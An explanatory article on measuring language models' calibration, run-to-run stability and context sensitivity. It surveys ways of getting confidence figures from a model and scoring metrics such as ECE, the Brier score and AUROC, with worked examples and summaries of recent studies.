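# Evaluating large language models on calibration, run-to-run stability and context sensitivity

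## The three properties and how a benchmark tests them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Developers and outside researchers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of judging success. They usually publish one figure per benchmark, accuracy, which is the share of tasks the model got right. Accuracy leaves out much of what a user would want to know, including the model's calibration, stability and context sensitivity. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. Stability is how consistent its results are when someone asks it the same question again. Context sensitivity is whether other material in the input changes the answer when it should and only then.

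### From tokens to an accuracy score

A model writes its answer in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36, so software that picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities would produce it about 36% of the time.

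A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Higher values make it pick unlikely tokens more often. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still produce different outputs. On some of the strongest models, users can no longer choose zero. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature setting from any request that uses the model's reasoning mode, and GPT-6 Astra has no way to turn that mode off. *Claude Fable 5*, AWS's page for that June 2026 model, lists 1.0 as the only temperature a request may set. Measuring how much an answer depends on chance therefore requires asking the same question more than once.

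An item is one question or task in a benchmark, and a run is one complete attempt at it with the input unchanged. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to building such tests, calls these a "task" and a "trial". A grader, which can be code, another language model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. Code is fast and repeatable but may reject a good answer in an unexpected form. A model handles free text better, but its verdicts vary, and people are slow and expensive. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in several steps with tools, may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the guide defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database. Accuracy is the share of items that pass.

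Grading errors affect every measure computed from the grader's verdicts. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When they kept only the 26 sound tasks, both accuracy and measured calibration improved. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong and marks its solution as a failure.

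### Three everyday examples

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers. Finding them requires discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a system needs both calibration and discrimination when a confidence threshold determines whether it acts, abstains or calls in a human.

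A stable model can still be wrong, just as a kitchen scale can show 500 grams every time the same bag of flour goes on it and be 40 grams out.

Good context sensitivity means changing an answer when, and only when, the context gives a good reason to. A pharmacist should tell a polite customer and a rude one the same dose of a painkiller, but a customer who mentions kidney disease may need a different dose, or a warning not to take it at all. For a language model, the context is everything in the input, including the wording of the question. A model fails if its answer shifts with the phrasing or an irrelevant remark, or if it gives a stock answer when the input contains a good reason to change it.

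### Three models with the same accuracy

In a hypothetical test, a tester runs models A, B and C five times on each item of a 100-item benchmark. The tester then rewords each question, keeping the same right answer, and tries the new version too. Models A and C get 80 items right on every pass, while B averages 80.

Model A gets the same 20 items wrong on every run, in both wordings. It reports 95% confidence for all 100 answers, so its confidence scores can't be used to identify the 20 wrong ones.

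Model B has an 80% chance of answering each item correctly on each attempt, so it fails on different items from run to run. Model C gives identical results on every run, but it fails on items 1 to 20 in the original wording and on items 21 to 40 in the second wording. Both models are well calibrated. On a typical pass, each gives 95% confidence to 80 of its answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% confidence to the other 20, of which 4 are right.

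| Items out of 100 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in a single run | 80 | about 80 | 80 |
| Right in all five runs, same wording | 80 | about 33 | 80 |
| Right in both wordings, one run of each | 80 | about 64 | 60 |
| Right among answers at 95% confidence | 80 of 100 | about 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 |

B's 33 comes from raising 0.8 to the fifth power, a quantity researchers call pass^5. In the next row, B and C lose items at nearly the same rate if the tester runs each wording only once, so the tester cannot tell which of them has trouble with wording. Repeating the original wording shows that it is C, because C's results stay the same but B's change on about 32 items. C scores 80 on both wordings, so its problem doesn't show in the averages and appears only when the tester compares the two wordings item by item.

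Calibration alone would not make A's errors easier to find. If its developer lowered every confidence figure to 80%, A would be calibrated, but the figures would still not distinguish the 20 failures from the correct answers.

Real models have a mix of these faults, to differing degrees. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models in much the same way, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026. Each model attempted each task five times, was given five paraphrases of the instructions, and rated its own confidence at the end. Calibration was noticeably better in the recent models. Consistency across runs had improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Two benchmarks, one of them cut to 26 tasks, are weak evidence for ranking models, but they do show that the properties need not improve together.

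### Notation

Write *i* for the item, *c* for the context and *r* for the run. The outcome *y*(*i*, *c*, *r*) is 1 if the grader passes the run and 0 if not, and *p*(*i*, *c*, *r*) is the model's confidence in that answer, between 0 and 1. With *N* items, one context for each and one run, accuracy is the average outcome:

accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ *y*(*i*, *c*, *r*)

- **Calibration** compares *p* with *y*. It needs many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and cannot be 80% right.
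- **Stability** holds *i* and *c* fixed and varies *r* alone.
- **Context sensitivity** holds *i* fixed and varies *c*, preferably with several runs for each context, for the reason that B and C illustrate.

Keeping *c* fixed takes some care in practice. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of the words that models choose to express risk, measured consistency over ten repetitions of each scenario and held the wording of the instruction constant across all ten. The wording varied only between scenarios, so it could not pass for instability. (The study's "calibration score" is something else again: it counts how often a model's choice of words contradicts the ordering implied by its own usage, and involves no comparison of *p* with *y*.)

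Running the same items repeatedly gives a better estimate of performance on those items but no information about questions that the benchmark leaves out. The sample size is therefore the number of items, so 100 items with five runs each are a sample of 100. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) applies this rule to an experiment with five repeated measurements per scenario. It takes the number of scenarios as the sample size and uses the repeats only to estimate the variation within each scenario.

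A change of context can also change the right answer, and the grader then needs a new answer key. The pharmacist's standard dose is graded *y* = 1 for the ordinary customer but may be graded *y* = 0 for the one with kidney disease. A test that only rewarded a model for giving the same answer in both contexts would give full marks to a model that ignored the disease.

### Why sameness is not correctness

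A model that picks option B on every multiple-choice question is perfectly stable across runs and unaffected by rewording, but it gets most of the questions wrong. Model A has a milder version of this problem, with 20 items that it gets wrong on every run.

Stable answers seem more likely to be correct. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compares a model's answers to questions on their own with its answers after the researchers add material that is on the same topic but should not affect the answer. Across 26 models and six benchmarks, answers that did not change tended to be correct. Stability can therefore help identify doubtful answers, but it cannot replace an answer key. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), for example, all seven language models responded reliably to which item they saw, so they were not just repeating a habitual output. Yet the strength of that response had a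 correlation of only 0.30 with how far a model's results were from random, and a simple measure of word similarity beat most of the models on the task.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the same two-sided demand to confidence, which should stay the same when two answers mean the same thing and change when their meanings differ. In a simulation in the paper, a confidence estimate based only on the question's difficulty, ignoring the answer, still did well on both calibration and discrimination. Tests therefore have to include both kinds of case. Anthropic gives the same advice about behaviour in general, reasoning that developers who test only one side end up optimising for that side. For example, a model rewarded only for ignoring distractions could learn to ignore evidence as well.

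### Acting on an answer or checking it

Suppose that checking an answer takes 5 minutes and always exposes an error, while an error that slips through wastes an hour. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above 5/60, or about 8%, which means confidence below about 92%. A user who follows this rule with model A checks nothing, since every answer comes at 95% confidence, and loses 20 hours per 100 answers to the 20 errors. With B or C, the same user spends 100 minutes checking the 20 doubtful answers and loses 4 hours to errors among the rest, for a total of 5 hours and 40 minutes. Checking all 100 would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, so A's user would do far better to ignore its confidence and check everything, but people tend not to do this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research that users are likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds sure and to double-check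 a right one that sounds hesitant.

Stability and context sensitivity matter for a different decision, whether to rely on an earlier test. If A passed an item last week, it will pass it today, and a user can avoid using it for the 20 items it fails. A pass from B is much weaker evidence that it will pass the next time. C's passes are reliable as long as customers phrase their questions as the tester did. How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the answers before they are acted on. Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable when it works unattended.

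People choosing a model can seldom look these figures up. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. Research papers do measure these properties, but mostly one at a time. According to *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), few reports give both calibration and robustness to rewording for the same models on the same examples.

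## Getting a confidence figure out of a language model

Scoring calibration requires two numbers for each answer, the outcome *y* and the confidence *p*. The grader supplies *y*, but the tester has to choose a method for obtaining *p*. Different methods can give very different figures for the same answer, and they also differ in cost and in how much access to the model's internals they require.

| Method | Source of the figure | Access needed | Extra cost |
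|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| P(True) | Probability of the token "true" when the tester asks whether the answer is right | Token probabilities | One short request |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase that the model writes | Text only | A few tokens or one short request |
| Agreement | Share of repeated answers that match | Text only | A full run for every extra answer |
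| Hedging and refusal | The wording of the answer | Text only | Interpreting the wording |

### Token confidence

A model computes token probabilities whether or not anyone wants a confidence figure. The simplest figure is their product, the probability of the whole answer, but products shrink as answers get longer. At 0.9 per token, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a thirty-token answer 0.04. Many testers therefore normalise for length by taking the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens:

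token confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T)^(1/*T*)

Both answers now score 0.9. The penalty for length is gone, but the score is no longer the probability that the model would write either answer.

The tester also has to decide which tokens count as the answer. In "The capital is Canberra", the first three words reveal little about whether Canberra is right, yet they affect the average. For multiple-choice questions, the tester can read the probability of the letter A, B, C or D, but only if the model starts with the letter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) points out that chat models often open with a word like "Certainly" or "Sure". The first token then doesn't indicate the answer.

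A more serious problem is that instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a base model to follow requests rather than just continue text, can worsen calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of six open-weight models on multiple-choice exam questions. Tuning raised accuracy, but also increased expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 0.13. Putting the question in chat format added another 0.03.

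*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that many tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all of the probability on one answer letter, for hard questions as well as easy ones. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards cannot help if they no longer vary with the chance of being right. Among models trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept a useful spread of probabilities, while gpt-oss and Magistral did not.

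### Stated confidence

The other obvious method is to ask the model how confident it is. With a widely used prompt that Tian and colleagues published in 2023, testers ask for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct" on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0. This method works even with closed models that return only text.

A tester can ask a model for its confidence before or after it answers, and the correct figure may differ. According to *CALIBER* (2026), confidence beforehand estimates whether the model will solve the problem, while confidence afterwards estimates whether the answer it gave is right. If a model solves an equation in six runs out of ten, the correct figure beforehand is 60% on every run. Afterwards, the ideal figure is close to 100% on the six correct runs and close to 0% on the other four.

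Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared asking for confidence before and after the answer in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models. Asking afterwards gave better calibration and discrimination in nearly all cases. Most gains were modest, and the largest were in mathematics. But asking afterwards requires a complete answer first, so the confidence figure cannot help decide whether to attempt the question.

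For the open models, Kale also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. On factual and logic questions, the probes' calibration error was little more than half that of the models' stated confidence. The comparison favours the probes, though, because only they were trained on examples with known outcomes.

The wording of the request also affects the confidence figure. *Calibration Is Not Enough* tried seven versions, which varied the scale and the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence"), among other things. On an index where higher means more stable, stated confidence scored 0.913, compared with 0.986 when only the prompt for the answer varied. *Look It Up* (2025) had a more reassuring result. It tried two wordings on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88.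 However, both wordings used the same scale and the word "confidence", and a correlation would not change if one of them raised every score by 0.1. The result is therefore better evidence for a stable ranking of answers than for stable calibration.

Models also report more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's turn of a conversation or the user's, then asked for the model's confidence in it. Confidence in the model's "own" answers was higher by an average of 0.16 with P(True), 0.18 with percentages and 0.27 with phrases such as "somewhat high". Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence. But the models rated all four options of each question, including options they would not have chosen, so the effect on answers they would choose themselves may be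 larger or smaller.

### The numbers that models favour

Most testers who ask for a whole number use a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, collected confidence on that scale from six models answering questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. (The study first appeared in March 2026 under the title *Rescaling Confidence*.) Each model had a favourite number:

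| Model | Favourite | Share of replies | Accuracy at that number | Share of top three numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 92% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 78% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 90% |

No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers, and this clustering does not depend on how the answers were graded. The accuracy column suggests heavy overconfidence, but some of that may come from grading errors. The study reports 78% accuracy for GPT-5.2 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, which seems low for a model of its generation.

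Dai and Wang then tried other scales, converting every reply to a figure between 0 and 1. A scale from 0 to 20 worked best, lowering ECE by 0.02 to 0.04 for all six models and improving discrimination. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. The 0–20 scale probably helped by reducing the models' tendency to answer with round numbers. In two open models that they examined token by token, multiples of five accounted for more than 92% of the probability on the 0–100 scale and less than 70% on the 0–20 scale.

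Scales with unusual limits did worse. When the lowest permitted number was 60, the models still gave numbers near the top, as if the scale started at 0. Converting these replies to a 0–1 scale distorts the result, because 90 becomes (90 − 60)/40, or 0.75. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside the range. Even a scale from 0 to 97 gave slightly worse discrimination than 0 to 100 for every model.

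### Agreement between repeated answers

A tester can also measure confidence without asking the model for it, by running the same item several times and counting how many answers match. If seven of ten runs give 42, the confidence in 42 is 0.7. The temperature has to be above zero so that the answers can differ. Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one and give confidence only in steps of 0.1.

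Numbers and option letters are easy to match, but "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, not Sydney" are different strings with the same answer. In 2023 Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar dealt with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and calculating how widely the model's probability was spread over the groups. They called the result semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*g*) × log *P*(*g*)

Here *P*(*g*) is the share of the probability in group *g*. Ten answers with the same meaning but different wording give an entropy of 0. A split of 70%, 20% and 10% between three meanings gives 0.80, using natural logarithms. Semantic entropy can rank questions by how uncertain the model is, but it is not a probability of being right, so a tester cannot compare it directly with accuracy. For that comparison, a tester can use the share of answers that match.

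Agreement between runs gives a misleading confidence figure when a model repeats a mistake, since a wrong date given on all ten runs gets a confidence of 1.0. Müller and colleagues add that the method can also fail when a question is ambiguous and several answers may be reasonable, or when there are mistakes in deciding which answers match.

### Hedging and refusal

Readers also judge confidence from phrases such as "I may be wrong", or from a refusal to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat this behaviour as a separate signal and note that users rely on what the text conveys because they never see token probabilities. To score this signal, a tester must turn it into numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced a fixed list of seven phrases evenly from "very low" at 0 to "very high" at 1, which puts "somewhat high" at 0.67. However, a model may not use the phrases in that way, and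 free text isn't limited to a fixed list. Refusals are even harder to score because they leave no answer to mark, and a model may refuse because of a safety rule even when it is confident about the facts.

### One answer, several confidence figures

Studies comparing token and stated confidence disagree about which is better. Tian and colleagues favoured stated confidence in 2023, whereas Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token confidence did better on less common questions. Their calibration errors can also move in opposite directions within one conversation. In an experiment in *Not One Belief* (2026), the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38 after a user tried to persuade the model to change its answer, while that of token confidence rose from 0.23 to 0.41.

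Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much such comparisons depend on the method of measurement. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, giving 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 items each. Each model gave a short answer and its stated confidence in a single reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness mark fixed, and computed the answer's token confidence after different texts, including the bare question followed by "Answer:" and the full prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability.

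| Average over 20 combinations | Bare question | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| ECE of token confidence | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| AUROC of token confidence | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

With the bare question, the absolute gap in ECE between token and stated confidence averaged 0.304. Switching to the full prompt changed the gap by an average of 0.287. For AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, the average gap was 0.145 and the average change was 0.189. On each measure, the better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only those where the 95% intervals clearly showed which method was better in both contexts.

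The two ECE figures for token confidence are nearly equal, but the errors were in opposite directions. Confidence was too low in 18 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the full prompt. The change in AUROC is more troubling, because raising or lowering all the scores together would not change it, so the context must have changed how the answers ranked against each other.

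Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. A chat model tends to answer a bare question in a sentence, so it probably gives a two-word answer a low probability even when that answer is right. Kim and Kang also tried a prompt that asked for a short guess without mentioning confidence. Between that prompt and the full prompt, the shift was only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and which method was better did not clearly change in any combination. The figure of 8 in 20 therefore applies to testers who start from a bare question, and a short-answer prompt removes much of the problem. Using a larger model does not seem to remove it, since four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed shifts at least as big. The study did not cover closed models or reasoning before the answer.

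Marking answers correct only if they exactly matched the reference also changed the ECE gap, by 0.181 when models were given the bare question but by only 0.005 with the full prompt. When models rated answers supplied to them, their stated confidence in a correct answer was on average only 0.056 higher than in another model's plausible wrong answer. On one dataset, writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of as a listed alternative raised its score by 0.114, about twice that difference.

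Kim and Kang reviewed 15 earlier comparisons and found that four left the context for the token or sampling-based score unstated. Their checklist asks researchers to report:

- the prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer
- that the token confidence and the mark both refer to the model's own answer
- the full text before the answer when they read the token probabilities, including chat formatting, and where the answer starts
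- how they combined the token probabilities
- the rule for marking an answer correct, and the answer format
- a ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE
- the method of computing ECE, including its bins
- paired intervals for the gap, with a winner named only where the intervals exclude zero
- the source and exact wording of any answer they supplied for rating

If a system uses confidence to decide whether to answer, the developer should set the threshold with the prompt the system will use. A threshold that suits an average token confidence of 0.149 is useless when the average is 0.732.

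### Long answers

The methods so far work best when the whole answer is either right or wrong. A 600-word account of a battle might make 30 claims, of which 27 are true. A confidence of 0.9 could mean that 90% of the claims are true or that there is a 90% chance that all of them are, and each meaning has to be scored differently. Token probabilities do not provide either figure, because the model spreads its probability over many equally good accounts. Testers often use a second model to split the text into claims and check each one. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) warn in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* that the second model's mistakes can badly distort the scores.

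Their own benchmark avoids the problem by using tasks with one exact long answer, such as multiplying matrices or predicting a program's output, so a simple program can check every element. Across more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, scores based on token probabilities beat stated confidence on both calibration and discrimination. But these scores were poor at locating errors within a long answer. For individual elements, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking whole lines worked better than ranking individual elements.

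Amit and colleagues also found that reasoning made models more accurate and better calibrated but worse at separating right parts from wrong ones. The gain in calibration came from the higher accuracy. They marked answers by position, so a model that left out one number could lose credit for everything after it.

Müller and colleagues compared four methods on 685,000 answers that 12 open-weight models gave to science and mathematics questions. The answers were long because the models wrote out their reasoning, with averages from 286 tokens on the simplest arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each answer led to a number or to a verdict on whether one multiple-choice option was correct, which allowed automatic marking.

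Of the four methods, only agreement between ten answers was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered on a few high numbers and, in the instruction-tuned models, had no correlation with accuracy. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on the hardest questions. P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether the answer was right or wrong. The fourth method, claim-conditioned probability, uses a second model to judge which alternative tokens would have changed the meaning, gives each token a confidence and multiplies these confidences together. The product becomes very small over a long text. At 0.99 per token, it is 0.06 after 286 tokens and about 3 in 100 billion after 2,403.

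This last failure does not show that token confidence fails in general, because the benchmark did not test the length-normalised version defined above on whole answers. Müller and colleagues excluded perplexity, a standard length-normalised measure, because its scores do not run from 0 to 1. But 1 divided by perplexity is the same as length-normalised token confidence, which does run from 0 to 1.

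The test conditions also favoured agreement, since numbers and yes-or-no verdicts are easy to match. Even so, rating a single option of one GPQA question took ten answers, or about 24,000 tokens on average. Müller and colleagues left out semantic entropy because, when they tried splitting answers into claims, they often got dozens or hundreds of trivial ones, each needing its own check. They do not claim that their result extends to fully open-ended writing, such as an essay, which has no final answer to match.

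## How calibration is scored

A tester calculates a calibration score from the confidence *p* and outcome *y* of each answer. The usual formulas measure different things and can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

Suppose two models, D and E, answer the same ten questions and each gets eight right. D gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. E gives 0.9 to its eight right answers and 0.3 to its two wrong ones. Only E's user can tell from the confidence scores which two answers to check.

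| Measure | Ideal value | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Smooth ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.136 |
| Signed calibration gap | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| Logarithmic score | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy after abstaining on 20% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

D comes out ahead on the three measures of calibration alone, and E on all the others.

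### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, a tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces the method to a 1977 paper by Murphy and Winkler. If a model is calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. D has a single point, on the diagonal at 0.8. E has one point above the diagonal (confidence 0.9, accuracy 100%) and one below it (confidence 0.3, accuracy 0%).

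Some diagrams place each point at the centre of its bin, which would move E's right answers from 0.9 to 0.95. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends using the bin's average confidence instead. A good diagram also shows how many answers are in each bin, since one of E's two points represents only two answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers:

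ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in bin *k*, and accₖ and confₖ are their accuracy and average confidence. For E, the sum is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. Some testers square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives 0.16 for E. Others report only the largest gap, which is 0.3 for E. All three are called "calibration error", so readers should check which one a paper uses.

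None of these figures shows whether the confidence is too high or too low. The signed calibration gap does:

signed gap = average confidence − accuracy

A positive gap means overconfidence. E's average confidence is 0.78 and its accuracy is 0.80, so its gap is −0.02, a slight underconfidence. Lane subtracts confidence from accuracy, so a positive gap there means underconfidence. The signed gap needs no bins, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the gap's absolute value is smaller than the ECE, as it is for E, the model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

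### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins because it scores each answer separately:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

D gets a Brier score of 0.04 on each right answer and 0.64 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.16. E gets 0.01 and 0.09, for an average of 0.026. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether its answers are right or wrong, so a model that scores above 0.25 does worse than one with no information. Brier's original version of the score gives double these values, and some papers still use it.

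The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability, and only by doing so. Suppose that an answer has a probability *q* of being right and the model reports *p*. The score is (1 − *p*)² if the answer is right and *p*² if it is wrong, so the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

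The term *q*(1 − *q*) does not depend on the report. The term (*p* − *q*)² is never negative, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. An honest report therefore has the lowest expected score.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) works through the case of *q* = 0.7. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 or hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.25.

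Some sensible-looking formulas do not reward honest reports. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct. Under the absolute error |*p* − *y*|, where lower is better, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. Developers who trained a model on this measure would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

The logarithmic score, also called log loss or negative log-likelihood, is strictly proper too:

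logarithmic score = −(1/*N*) × Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

The log score gives a penalty of −ln *p* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one, so D scores 0.50 and E scores 0.16. In Roitman's example, reporting honestly gives an expected score of 0.61, hedging at 0.5 gives 0.69 and exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.76. The log score penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 0.99 scores 4.6, compared with 0.98 on the Brier score.

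A single wrong answer given with a confidence of exactly 1 makes the logarithmic score for the whole test infinite. This matters in practice because some language models report 100% confidence in most of their answers. Testers can cap the confidence, but the result then depends on the cap they choose. The penalty for each such error is 4.6 with a cap of 0.99 and 6.9 with a cap of 0.999. A mistake in the answer key can lead to the same penalty, as Lane points out. The Brier score avoids both problems because its penalty for a single answer is at most 1.

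### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score combines several properties in one number. If the tester groups together all answers with the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- **Reliability** = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (confₖ − accₖ)². This is the calibration part, and despite its name, lower is better.
- **Resolution** = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (accₖ − acc)², where acc is the accuracy over all answers. It is high when some confidence levels have much better accuracy than others.
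- **Uncertainty** = acc × (1 − acc). It depends only on how often the model is right.

Both models are right 80% of the time, so both have an uncertainty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. D has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16. E's resolution is 0.16, the highest possible, because each of its confidence levels contains only right answers or only wrong ones. Its score is therefore 0.026 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.026, which equals its calibration error.

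The split also shows what a developer could repair. Changing E's 0.9 to 1 and its 0.3 to 0 would lower its score on these ten questions to 0. Replacing numbers in this way can't improve D's score, because D gave all ten answers the same number and they would all change together.

Lane warns that the split is uninformative when every answer has a different confidence. Each group then contains one answer, so resolution always equals uncertainty and reliability equals the whole Brier score. The split works well for stated confidence, which clusters on a few values. The tester has to bin token confidence first, and the three parts then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

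### Ranking answers and abstaining

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", ignores the level of the confidence figures and depends only on their order. The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and checks which has the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs)

D and E each have 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. All of D's pairs are ties, so D scores 0.5. All of E's are in the correct order, so E scores 1.

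AUROC can be very unstable when a model makes few mistakes. If E had given one of its two wrong answers a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.3, its AUROC would have fallen from 1 to 0.5. AUROC is undefined for a model that gets everything right, which is a growing problem on benchmarks that the strongest models have nearly solved.

Any adjustment that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence leaves AUROC unchanged. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Platt scaling, which passes confidence scores through an S-shaped curve fitted to separate data. On trivia questions, Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 0.044 to 0.010, while GPT-4's rose from 0.101 to 0.232. Mistral-7B's AUROC stayed at 0.621 and GPT-4's at 0.789.

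Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because it does not show whether stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, under the earlier rule of taking 5 minutes to check any answer below about 92% confidence, E's user would check all ten answers, because even the right ones have a confidence of only 0.9. That would take 50 minutes when 10 would be enough. But a developer with enough graded answers can correct E's confidence values, while no correction would give D the ranking it lacks.

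Accuracy at a chosen rate of abstention expresses the quality of a ranking in terms that a user can apply directly. The tester drops a fixed share of the answers, starting with the least confident, and computes the accuracy of the rest:

accuracy after abstention = right answers kept / all answers kept

Dropping 20% leaves E with eight answers, all of them right. D's answers are tied, so the tester has to drop two at random, and the expected accuracy stays at 80%. Plotting the result for every rate gives the accuracy-rejection curve. A related figure, AURC, starts with the most confident answer, adds the others in order and averages the error rate along the way. It is about 0.03 for E and 0.20 for D. (Other tests put a price on each wrong answer instead of fixing the rate of abstention.)

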